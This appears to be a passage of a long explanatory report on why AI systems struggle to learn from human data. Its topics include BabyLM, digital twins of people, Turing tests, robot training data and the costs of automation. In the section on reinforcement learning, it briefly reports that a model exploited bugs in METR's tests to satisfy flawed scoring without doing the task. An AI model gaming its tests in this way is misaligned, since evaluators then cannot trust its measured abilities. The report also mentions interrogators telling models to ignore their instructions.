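Researchers have tried to close the gap since 2023 through the annual BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track, and may go through the text about ten times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular idea in the 2025 round was to present the text in a helpful order, as a school curriculum does, but that changes to the network's design or its training task worked better. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive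 Transformers* (2026) describes the model that won the 10-million-word track on language tasks. The model learns by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changes during training.

Entries beat the organisers' baselines in two of the four tracks, the 10-million-word track and a new one in which a larger model gives the learner feedback. One of the permitted teachers was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, so the learner needed little text only because its teacher had already learned from trillions of words. The organisers considered testing the models by asking them questions, but found that the models had too little training for that. The ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt seems to develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds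 a track with text in English, Dutch and Chinese.

The BabyLM results suggest that learning methods improve slowly and that nobody has yet found one as efficient as a child. This is a more ordinary difficulty than the one the Ingenia theorem was supposed to show, which was that no method could learn human behaviour from examples.

### What people leave out of writing

Most of what people say and think never reaches the web. At 16,000 words a day each, six billion adults speak as many words in 26 days as the whole web contains. People record even less of their private reasoning. Anna's finished tax return shows the deduction she claimed, but not the two she considered and rejected, or the client's remark that made her suspicious.

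Models learn from finished papers, published code and edited pictures, but the failed attempts, colleagues' objections and slow growth of judgment behind them mostly go unrecorded. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) calls this the process gap and argues that more text of the same kind cannot fill it, just as nobody learns to prove theorems only by reading completed proofs.

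Long projects are scarce as well as poorly recorded. In 2,000 working hours, a person can finish 2,000 one-hour tasks or one year-long project. Even if people recorded all their work, the same number of hours would yield 2,000 times fewer examples of year-long projects than of one-hour tasks. Tacit skill is even harder to record, because people cannot put it into words when they try. Physical skill is the extreme case, and robot developers have to collect their own data at great expense.

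The argument is strongest for a model that only imitates text, though some working is public, for instance in software revision histories and forum arguments. A system can also learn from its own attempts. Richardson and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning carries out part of the cycle of trial and correction, but they say present agents lack the step of deciding what the problem is. METR's finding that models could not design useful new tests of AI systems is consistent with that criticism.

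They also hold, much as Block argued, that intelligence lies in the process rather than its results. The missing records matter to Anna's clients only if a system can't get the tax return right without them.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers can have models write their own training data, but errors can build up. If one client in 1,000 has an unusual kind of trust, and a model writes 1,000 sample cases drawn at random with the right frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes the trust. A new model trained only on these samples would never learn that this kind of trust exists. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose rare cases first and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this collapse does not happen if developers keep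 the human text and add the synthetic text to it.

Avoiding collapse is a modest achievement, because a model's own writing contains nothing about the world that the model had not already picked up. New knowledge must come from elsewhere, and the best source so far is automatic checking. A program can verify a proof, run code or determine who won a game, and reinforcement learning can then reward the model based on the result.

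Where such checks exist, systems have gone well beyond their human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked solutions. The training raised its accuracy on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad from 15.6% to 71%. R1-Zero had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the method supplemented human data rather than replacing it.

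A model can satisfy a flawed scoring program without doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, exploited bugs in METR's tests. Much of Anna's work has no scoring program. It may be years before anyone knows whether she gave a nervous client good advice, and they may never know.

Reinforcement learning helps least when the aim is to resemble people. No program can check a model's guess at what Anna would say about a borderline deduction, because only Anna can confirm it. Rewarding correct answers may even make a model less like her, because she makes mistakes. When Peng and colleagues repeated their test of digital twins with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the older GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results. Park and colleagues similarly found that, given only people's demographic details, Claude Opus 5.5 produced answers that varied much less than real people's, while the older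 GPT-4o hardly had this problem.

### The human consistency ceiling

Some of the disagreement between a model and a person is the person's own doing. Suppose Anna says yes to a certain question 90% of the time and no 10% of the time. If someone asks her twice, her answers agree with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

A simulation that varies as a person does shouldn't be expected to match her more often than she agrees with herself. But a model that always gives her most likely answer can exceed that rate. If she says yes 90% of the time, a model that always says yes would match her 90% of the time, while her own answers would agree with each other less often.

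The same reasoning applies to the 79.5% of answers that participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated after two weeks. If every question had two options and people were equally unsure about all of them, the best possible model would match 88% of answers. If people were certain about 59% of the questions and chose at random on the rest, it would match only 79.5%. The real ceiling for two-option questions lies between these figures.

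Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people match their own answers when asked again. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% in the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study is such a ratio. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own, not 85% of the time. Simulations given only demographic details scored about 70% on the same measure.

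Dividing this way makes weak models look good. In the latest version of the study, predicting that every participant gives the sample's most common answer matches 59.3% of responses, which is 75% of the human figure of 79.5%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a model closes.

| Method of answering | Answers matched | Share of human consistency | Distance covered from the most common answer |
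|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35.0% | 44% | Below the baseline |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants, with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

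### Simulating people from interviews

For the data behind this table, an AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It asked about their life stories and views on social issues, and followed up on what they said. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five games for real money and took part in five published psychology experiments. To simulate someone, the researchers put that person's interview or answers into the model's prompt and told the model to imitate them. They withheld the answers to the questions they scored, and removed survey questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

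The interview still contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Drawing on such information is a legitimate way to know someone, but the results are therefore best for questions close to what the person has already discussed.

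A language model also had no great advantage over older methods here. A set of decision trees, a standard statistical technique, matched 72.6% of answers using demographic details and people's other survey responses. But the decision trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, so its main advantage is that it can attempt questions nobody has answered before.

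### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Digital twins have done badly on unfamiliar questions. Peng and colleagues' 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, against 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about the person, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The twins also barely improved on a model that knew nothing about the person.

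Accuracy in this study is one minus the average error as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Their twins might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one, so accuracy is the same, but the two people are now in the right order.

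The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they modeled, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins rank two randomly chosen people correctly 56% of the time. Human inconsistency cannot explain a correlation this low, because even if people's answers correlated only 0.5 with their own repeated answers, a perfect model would reach about 0.71.

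The twins fall short largely because their answers stay too close to the model's default opinions. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did. On average, their answers were also closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. On questions of knowledge and reasoning, they too often answered correctly where those people made mistakes. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

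Park and colleagues found the opposite on one of these points. Their best simulations agreed with the real person more often (73% of the time) than with a generic simulation (64%). A better model may partly explain this, but the questions also differ. Their survey covers politics, religion and family, which people had talked about at length. Peng and colleagues asked about topics like hiring algorithms and online advertising, and 500 answers about personality and economic preferences may not help much in predicting what someone thinks about those.

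Correlations from the two projects are also hard to compare. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues' original study calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone trusts doctors more than car dealers, so a model that predicts this for everyone will correlate well with almost anybody's answers, even if it cannot distinguish one person from another. Calculating correlations across people for each question removes this advantage.

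*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested how well models could predict personality scores from people's own writing. Here too, most models' predictions stayed near the population average. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits.

### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a model directly on human decisions. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a Llama model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns which one pays better. Centaur predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, including in some experiments it was not trained on.

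Richardson and colleagues summarise the criticism. Centaur's predictions stop matching people's choices when small changes to a task's wording alter what the task means to them. Centaur also often still predicts people's choices when critics remove the instructions or replace them with misleading ones, so it may not use the instructions as a participant does. Its predictions probably stay accurate partly because its input includes each participant's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict that without information about what the buttons do.

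The criticism counts against Centaur more as a theory of how people think than as a predictor of what they do. A bigger question for prediction is how well it carries over to new situations. When Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model Centaur is built on, or the unfamiliar format of their questions. Another study, cited by Richardson and colleagues, found that Centaur behaved more like people than leading AI agents did, but its behaviour could still be distinguished from people's. Training on how people went about a task, as well as on what they chose, helped on the tasks in the training data but very little on new ones.

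### Matching averages and matching individuals

A model can reproduce a population's overall answers while predicting each person's answer poorly. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time matches the overall result, but it agrees with each person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always answers yes agrees with 60 of the 100 people, but its overall result is 100% yes instead of 60%. Without information that separates the people who answer yes from those who answer no, improving one of these scores makes the other worse.

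*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) aims only at the first target and uses no individual records. On new questions from familiar kinds of survey, the model's predictions for groups were off by about 4.5 percentage points, meaning that 4.5% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match the real distribution. Applying the national result to every group gave an error of 5.6 points. The model did better, but groups differ so little that the national result alone comes close.

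The twins' average answers are also unreliable when the questions are unusual. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). They calculate that surveying roughly ten real people would give an equally good estimate.

Simulating experiments adds another difficulty, because the simulation has to predict how much a treatment changes people's answers. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations ranked the effects almost in the right order but typically overestimated their size by a factor of 4.9. Because the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, someone who planned a study from these simulations would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

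### The newest Turing tests

Conversation with strangers is an easier test for a machine to pass, because the judge has no particular person to compare it with. Of the games that Jones and Bergen ran, 61% included small talk and only 12% included any test of knowledge or reasoning. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about subjects like love and the weather. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Knowing a lot about language models did not help them.

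The models still relied on people to tell them how to behave. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. The human witnesses also had no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen say people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds.

Talking for longer did not help the Finnish judges whom Segersven and Henttonen studied. The judges recorded 178 judgments during their conversations, of which 66 were correct, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where every participant judged which of the others were human. People mistook some models for humans, although human habits remained partly recognisable.

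Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to recorded dialogues classified 73% of them correctly, and 84% of those between a human and a machine. AI systems classified an average of 45% correctly.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the written test harder by requiring the system to imitate a particular person. A judge who knows that person chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be them. The researchers built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. When the system competed with the real person, 13 of 20 judges picked the real person. When it competed with a friend pretending to be that person, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

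Neither result differs clearly from chance. With 20 rounds, the judges' true success rate could be from about 43% to 82%. The rules also helped the impersonators, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask what someone had given them for their birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another test, based on a decade of one volunteer's messages, in which imitations failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

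### Whether more data about a person closes the gap

More information about a person makes a simulation more accurate, but the gains shrink quickly. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, the simulations still matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for the whole interview. The remaining 24 minutes' worth of material provided about three-quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographic details. If every further fivefold increase also added 2.3 points, reaching 79.5% would take more than 2,000 hours of interviews per person. This projection rests on only two measurements, but it suggests that longer interviews alone will not be enough.

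Adding a different kind of information helps more. Combining survey answers with the interview raised the match by 3.4 points, and each helped most on different topics. Training a smaller model on other participants' data raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same training with demographic details alone reached only 62.2%, so the model needed both personal information and examples of how it relates to people's answers. Peng and colleagues found that condensing a person's 500 answers to a tenth of their length made almost no difference, which suggests that much of the material was redundant or that the model could not use it.

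Imitating a person's writing style may also require a different method from imitating their views. In the test with the volunteer's messages, further training on the messages captured everyday style better, while looking up relevant messages during the conversation captured opinions and preferences better.

The games played for money are the clearest case in which giving simulations more information about each person did not help. People chose consistently, with a correlation of 0.90 between their first choices and their choices two weeks later. Simulations with only demographic details reached 0.56, while those with interviews or surveys reached 0.45 to 0.50. Training on other participants' choices reduced the average error, but it did so by making the model give almost everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews record the values people profess without showing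 how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose asking people to divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, to see whether those choices predict behavior that interviews do not.

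## Physical work and robots

Interviews, surveys and web pages record what people say and decide, but hardly anything about how they use their hands. A language model can draft a tax return, but *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, no robot could clean a kitchen from start to finish.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

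Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why sight and movement are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain carries out the older skills unconsciously, so people find them effortless and assume they are simple. If Moravec was right, engineers should expect the oldest skills to be the hardest to copy.

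*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose robot controllers on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. The best controller, π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials. It stacked bowls six times out of ten but never plugged in a charger. Experienced people who controlled the same kinds of robot remotely succeeded every time.

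The evolutionary explanation for Moravec's paradox has held up less well. Animals walked and recognised objects long before anyone used tools, so by this explanation those skills should be harder to replicate than handling objects. Yet robots can now run and do backflips, and neural networks can recognise faces, while handling objects remains very hard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers chose to work on and does not predict which will prove difficult. The amount of training data available seems to predict difficulty better than a skill's evolutionary age does. Language models could learn from text on the web, and walking robots can practise in simulation, but there is no comparable source of data for handling objects.

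### The robot data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, put a number on this shortage. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The text for Llama 3 alone gives nearly the same figure, for someone who reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

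12 × 10¹² words ÷ 240 words per minute = 5 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 95,000 years

Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands sent to each motor. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. People produced it by controlling robots remotely, or teleoperating them, while the machines recorded every movement. Goldberg told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of this work yields only eight hours of data. At one year of data per year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up with language models.

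The calculation shows how little robot data existed, but not how much robots need. Children learn physical skills from far less data, as they do language, though evolution helps them. A five-year-old has been awake for about two and a half years and handles cups and buttons better than any robot, so the gap is at most a limit of current training methods.

Developers have tried several ways around the shortage of robot training data. Simulation can generate unlimited practice and works well for flying and walking, but it is unreliable for handling objects because grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from flat images.

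Robots already at work are another source of training data. In four years, Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data from robots that sort packages. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then training them on the data they record. Such data are plentiful but cover only the tasks the robots already do.

The fastest growth in data has come from recording people directly. Generalist gives workers wearable devices that capture their movements. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed that robotics was no longer limited by data. Five months later, in April 2026, its *GEN-1* reported nearly twice as many hours of data. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, and Xiaomi, in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, have also collected far more robot data than Goldberg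 counted.

| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in Goldberg's comparison | About 9,000 | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 20,000 | 2 |
| Xiaomi | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | About 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | 57 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language models | 876 million | 100,000 |

More data seems to help. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, which are scored with partial credit, Xiaomi's model scored 20 out of 100, compared with 13 for the previous best and 5.5 for the model by Wu and colleagues. Expert human operators scored 80. The models differ in design as well as data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Generalist reports that, with about an hour of robot data per task, average success on a set of simple tasks was 19% for models without prior training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. Nobody outside the company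 has checked these figures.

Physical data is affordable to collect by the standards of the AI industry, although Dettmers considers it too expensive. Recording 876 million hours of people's work at $20 an hour would cost about $18 billion, less than a one-gigawatt data centre. Making the data varied enough may be harder. When Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting and clutter in their simulated scenes, the controller that had scored highest in the standard scenes dropped from 22 to 1.6.

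### Hands, touch and power

A better controller would help a robot even without a better body. The people who operated RoboDojo's robots completed every task with only simple grippers. More delicate work requires more capable hardware, and the human body has several advantages for such work.

| | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Independent movements in one hand | More than 20 | One in a simple gripper, about 20 in the most complex hands |
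| Touch | About 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres in each hand | None in many grippers; Figure says its newest fingertips detect a weight of 3 grams |
| Power during moderate physical work | 300 to 400 watts, from food | About 460 watts for the humanoid Figure 03 |
| Working time without refuelling | A full shift | 2 hours for the best four-legged robots, 5 for Figure 03 by its maker's account, 10 to 20 for wheeled robots |

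Touch matters because a hand usually hides what it is holding. When an object starts to slip, touch lets people tighten their grip before they consciously notice. A robot without touch has to infer the slip from camera images. Turning a key in a lock is especially difficult without a sense of force. Teleoperation has the same weakness because the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches.

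Electricity for robots is cheap, but batteries store little energy for their weight. A robot that draws 460 watts and works at a quarter of human speed uses about 1.8 kilowatt-hours to do what a person does in an hour, which costs 18 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Lithium batteries store about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, while body fat stores about 9. Muscles waste roughly three-quarters of their energy, but fat still delivers about ten times as much work per kilogram as batteries do. Mobile robots therefore have to stop often to recharge or swap batteries, whereas an arm bolted to a factory floor can stay plugged in.

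People also heal, while robots need repairs. The robotics company Figure reported in 2025 that its previous humanoid had worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, which is less than eight months of full-time work for a person. It said the forearm was the part that failed most often. Conventional factory arms run for many years, but it is harder to make a light, flexible hand that durable.

### Response time

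A glass falling from a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.39 seconds. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 19 in that time, too few to reason about how to catch it. Human fingers tighten on a slipping object in less than a tenth of a second.

Memory speed sets a minimum delay. To choose its next action, a conventional network must read all its parameters from memory, so

shortest delay = size of the parameters in bytes ÷ bytes read per second

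Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed to fit inside robots, can read about 273 billion bytes from memory per second. At one byte per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes at least 26 milliseconds per decision, and one with 100 billion takes at least 0.37 seconds. A data-centre chip can run the larger model about 30 times faster, but the robot then depends on a network connection, which adds delay and sometimes fails.

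Large models can be too slow to control a robot's movements directly, so engineers divide the work between a large model and a smaller, faster one. In Figure's Helix system, a 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second, while an 80-million-parameter network adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Other controllers plan about a second of movement at a time, but the robot then acts on an outdated picture of the scene. Working faster makes this worse because objects move further between observations.

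Physical work also rules out one way of using computation to improve accuracy, which is to make many attempts and keep the best. OpenAI's o1 could do this with 1,000 answers to a mathematics problem, but a robot cannot do it when pouring hot oil. The robot can practice in simulation, but only as well as the simulator models the oil.

Total computation looks like less of an obstacle than speed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that physical tasks need vastly more computation than cognitive ones, and cites 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for handling objects and navigating. Bara calls the model's numbers rough estimates. Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain, which handles both kinds of task, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the bottom of that range.

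### What robots do outside the laboratory

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence task by task. Many of the figures come from the companies that make the robots.

| Task | Success | Speed relative to a person | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in Amazon's warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human | Staff step in on rare items |
| Unloading heavy boxes from containers | Over 99% | Apparently faster | An employee moves the robot into place |
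| Folding towels for commercial laundries | 99% acceptable | About 60%, measured on napkins | None during a 24-hour test on napkins |
| Taking out rubbish in offices and on campuses | Not published | About 10% | Remote operators handle many unusual cases |

The two warehouse robots are special-purpose machines. Amazon's is a fixed arm in an area closed to people, and the other only unloads boxes. The laundry robot runs on a more general model, but it handles towels and napkins that all look alike.

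Robots become less reliable as objects and surroundings vary. Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed 95% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans, at a fifth of human speed or less. They averaged about 52% on a set of difficult household challenges that included using a key. The company has shown its robots folding laundry and tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, which is rare. Most demonstrations use the objects and rooms the robot trained on, and Rivière and Denain regard this failure to show transfer to new settings as the main bottleneck.

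Small tests can make robots look more dependable than they are. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) criticises typical evaluations as narrow and says they usually involve fewer than 15 trials at a time. A robot that succeeds 15 times out of 15 could still have a true success rate of only 82%. Generalist's run of 86 T-shirts without human intervention could happen at a true success rate of about 97%, while its 1,800 packed blocks are much better evidence. The choice of test affects results even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives success rates of 89.4% on one set of simulated tasks and 12% on household tasks.

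### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of an hour of robot time is

(price ÷ years of life + yearly maintenance) ÷ hours worked per year + electricity + supervision

Rivière and Denain report prices of $20,000 for 1X's Neo humanoid and $130,000 for Figure's. Suppose that either robot lasts three years, works 20 hours a day for 350 days a year, and needs annual maintenance costing a tenth of its price. Suppose also that one person, who costs $30 an hour, looks after ten robots.

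| Cost per hour | $20,000 robot | $130,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $0.95 | $6.19 |
| Maintenance | $0.29 | $1.86 |
| Electricity | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Supervision | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $4.29 | $11.10 |
| Cost of doing what a person does in an hour, at a quarter of human speed | $17 | $44 |

An American warehouse worker costs an employer roughly $25 to $30 an hour, so a cheap humanoid robot would cost less if it could do the same job. But the cheaper humanoids are among the least capable. In the plant-watering demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed, a $13,500 robot spilled water on the floor and the leaves, and another robot, Neo, did not appear to be working autonomously.

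Reliability affects cost mainly through supervision. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, or about 300 an hour, so a 99% success rate means three failures an hour. If each takes a person two minutes to fix, one person can supervise ten robots. At 95%, there are 15 failures an hour, and one person can supervise only two robots. Supervision then costs $15 per robot-hour, which raises the cheaper robot's cost at a quarter of human speed from $17 to $65.

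The assumed life of 21,000 hours is also generous, at nearly 17 times the hours Figure reported from BMW. If the $130,000 robot wore out after 5,000 hours, its purchase price alone would come to $26 an hour. Low use also raises the hourly cost. A $20,000 robot that does chores for two hours a day costs about $12 an hour before supervision. If it works at a quarter of human speed, it costs about $48 to do the housework a person does in an hour.

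Long working days can make up for a robot's slowness, as Rivière and Denain argue, but only if the robot is fast enough. A robot that works 20 hours a day does as much as a person on an eight-hour shift if it reaches 40% of human speed, and they put most robots between 10% and 33%. Elon Musk has predicted that Tesla's humanoid could do five times as much in a year as a person because it can work around the clock, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. A year has 8,760 hours, only 4.4 times a full-time worker's 2,000, so even a robot that never stopped to charge would have to work faster than a person.

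### Robotaxis

Driving is the physical skill that machines have matched most convincingly at scale. Alphabet's Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though the margin of error is wide because such crashes are rare. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two liability claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

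Waymo took part in both studies, but insurance claims are less likely to be missed than minor crashes. Deaths are still too rare to compare on this evidence, since American drivers average a little over one per 100 million miles. The cars also make mistakes that few careful drivers would make. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

Driving was easier to automate than housework for two reasons. A car has to avoid touching things, and an error of ten centimetres rarely matters on the road but ruins a grasp. Simulation also works much better for driving. By 2021, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 114 years of real driving and 114,000 years of simulated driving, slightly more than Goldberg's gap.

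The cars still need remote staff to advise them in unfamiliar situations. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. At $30 an hour each, they would cost 70 cents per car-hour, a small fraction of a driver's pay. Vehicles, sensors, cleaning and charging cost more. Passengers were not saving money in the spring of 2025, when the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Prices reflect what passengers will pay, not only costs, but the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost over $4 billion in 2024. Waymo had matched human drivers on safety but had not yet shown that it could do so at a lower cost.

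### How much manual work is worth automating

Rivière and Denain argue that cheap, adaptable robots would suit small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. They are responding to some observers who think better robot hands would change little. As they describe this view, simple machines already do the repetitive tasks in factories and people mostly do work that needs judgment, so there are few jobs left for a more dexterous robot.

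American wages suggest that the sceptical view applies to only part of manual work. Official figures for 2024 show that roughly 53 million people worked in production, transport, construction, repair, cleaning, farming and food service. They earned about $2.5 trillion, or nearly a quarter of all US wages. Production workers earned only about a sixth of the $2.5 trillion. Most of the rest went to people in places that employers cannot easily redesign around a robot, such as kitchens and building sites. Construction firms are short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers, so weak demand can't explain why robots do so little of this work.

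The wage bill still overstates what a robot could save, because most jobs combine many tasks. If a hotel cleaner spends 30% of the day making beds, a robot that only makes beds can save at most 30% of the cleaner's wages, and less if someone has to take it from room to room. But wages leave out unpaid housework. Rivière and Denain expect that many households would buy a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at about $20,000.

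## When an AI system is cheaper than a person

An employer who could give a job to an AI system still has to work out whether that would save money. In the example of Anna's tax returns, checking the drafts and redoing the bad ones cost far more than the computing, and the same is often true of other office work.

### The rule for replacing a person

Suppose Anna charges $100 to write a letter to the tax office. An AI system drafts the letter, someone checks the draft, and if it isn't good enough, Anna writes the letter herself. The comparison needs four quantities:

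- *H*, the cost of having a person do the task
- *a*, the cost of running the AI system once
- *c*, the cost of checking its work
- *p*, the probability that the work is good enough

The firm pays *a* and *c* every time, but pays *H* only when the system fails. The average cost is therefore *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, which is less than *H* when

*a* + *c* < *pH*

Setting the system up also costs money. If set-up costs *F* and the firm uses the system *N* times, each use has to bear a share of it:

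*a* + *c* + *F*/*N* < *pH*

If 80% of the drafts are good enough, they save an average of $80 per letter. Checking each draft costs $30, so the AI system can cost at most $50 per letter, including each letter's share of the set-up cost. If fewer than 30% of the drafts were good enough, even a free system would lose money, because checking would cost more than the good drafts saved.

The rule assumes that a failed draft is worthless. If Anna could repair one for $40 instead of starting again for $100, the firm could pay up to $62 for the AI system, rather than $50.

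### Rare tasks, costly errors and work that is hard to check

Set-up costs matter most for rare tasks. Suppose the system costs $5 per letter to run and $9,000 to connect to the firm's records. Each letter then costs $55 on average before set-up, which saves $45, so the firm needs 200 letters to recover the $9,000. A national chain that sends 4,000 letters a year would recover it in under three weeks. If Anna writes 40 a year, recovering it would take five years, and the system might be obsolete by then.

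Some work takes almost as long to check as to do. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the figures in a letter add up, but may have to research the legal question from scratch to find out whether the letter left out a better argument. If checking costs $85, a system that succeeds 80% of the time doesn't save money even if it is free to use.

Reviewers also miss mistakes. If the reviewer overlooks one bad draft in 20, 1% of letters go out with a serious mistake. At $5,000 per mistake, that adds $50 to the average cost of a letter, which is about as much as the firm could have paid for the AI system. Anna makes mistakes too, so the firm should count only the losses beyond those it would have had with her.

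When errors cost little, it may be better not to check. If a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile only when an undetected error costs more than *H* + *c*/(1 − *p*). That threshold is $250 at 80% success. It rises to $3,100 at 99% because the firm would pay for 100 checks, on average, to find one bad letter.

### Why the last few per cent may not pay

Each halving of the failure rate saves half as much as the one before. Cutting the rate from 20% to 10% saves $10 per $100 task, but cutting it from 2.5% to 1.25% saves only $1.25. The computation needed usually grows with each halving. Suppose a system with a 20% failure rate costs 10 cents to run, and each halving takes five times as much computation.

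| Failure rate | Running cost | Average cost of redoing failures | Total, before checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.10 | $20.00 | $20.10 |
| 10% | $0.50 | $10.00 | $10.50 |
| 5% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
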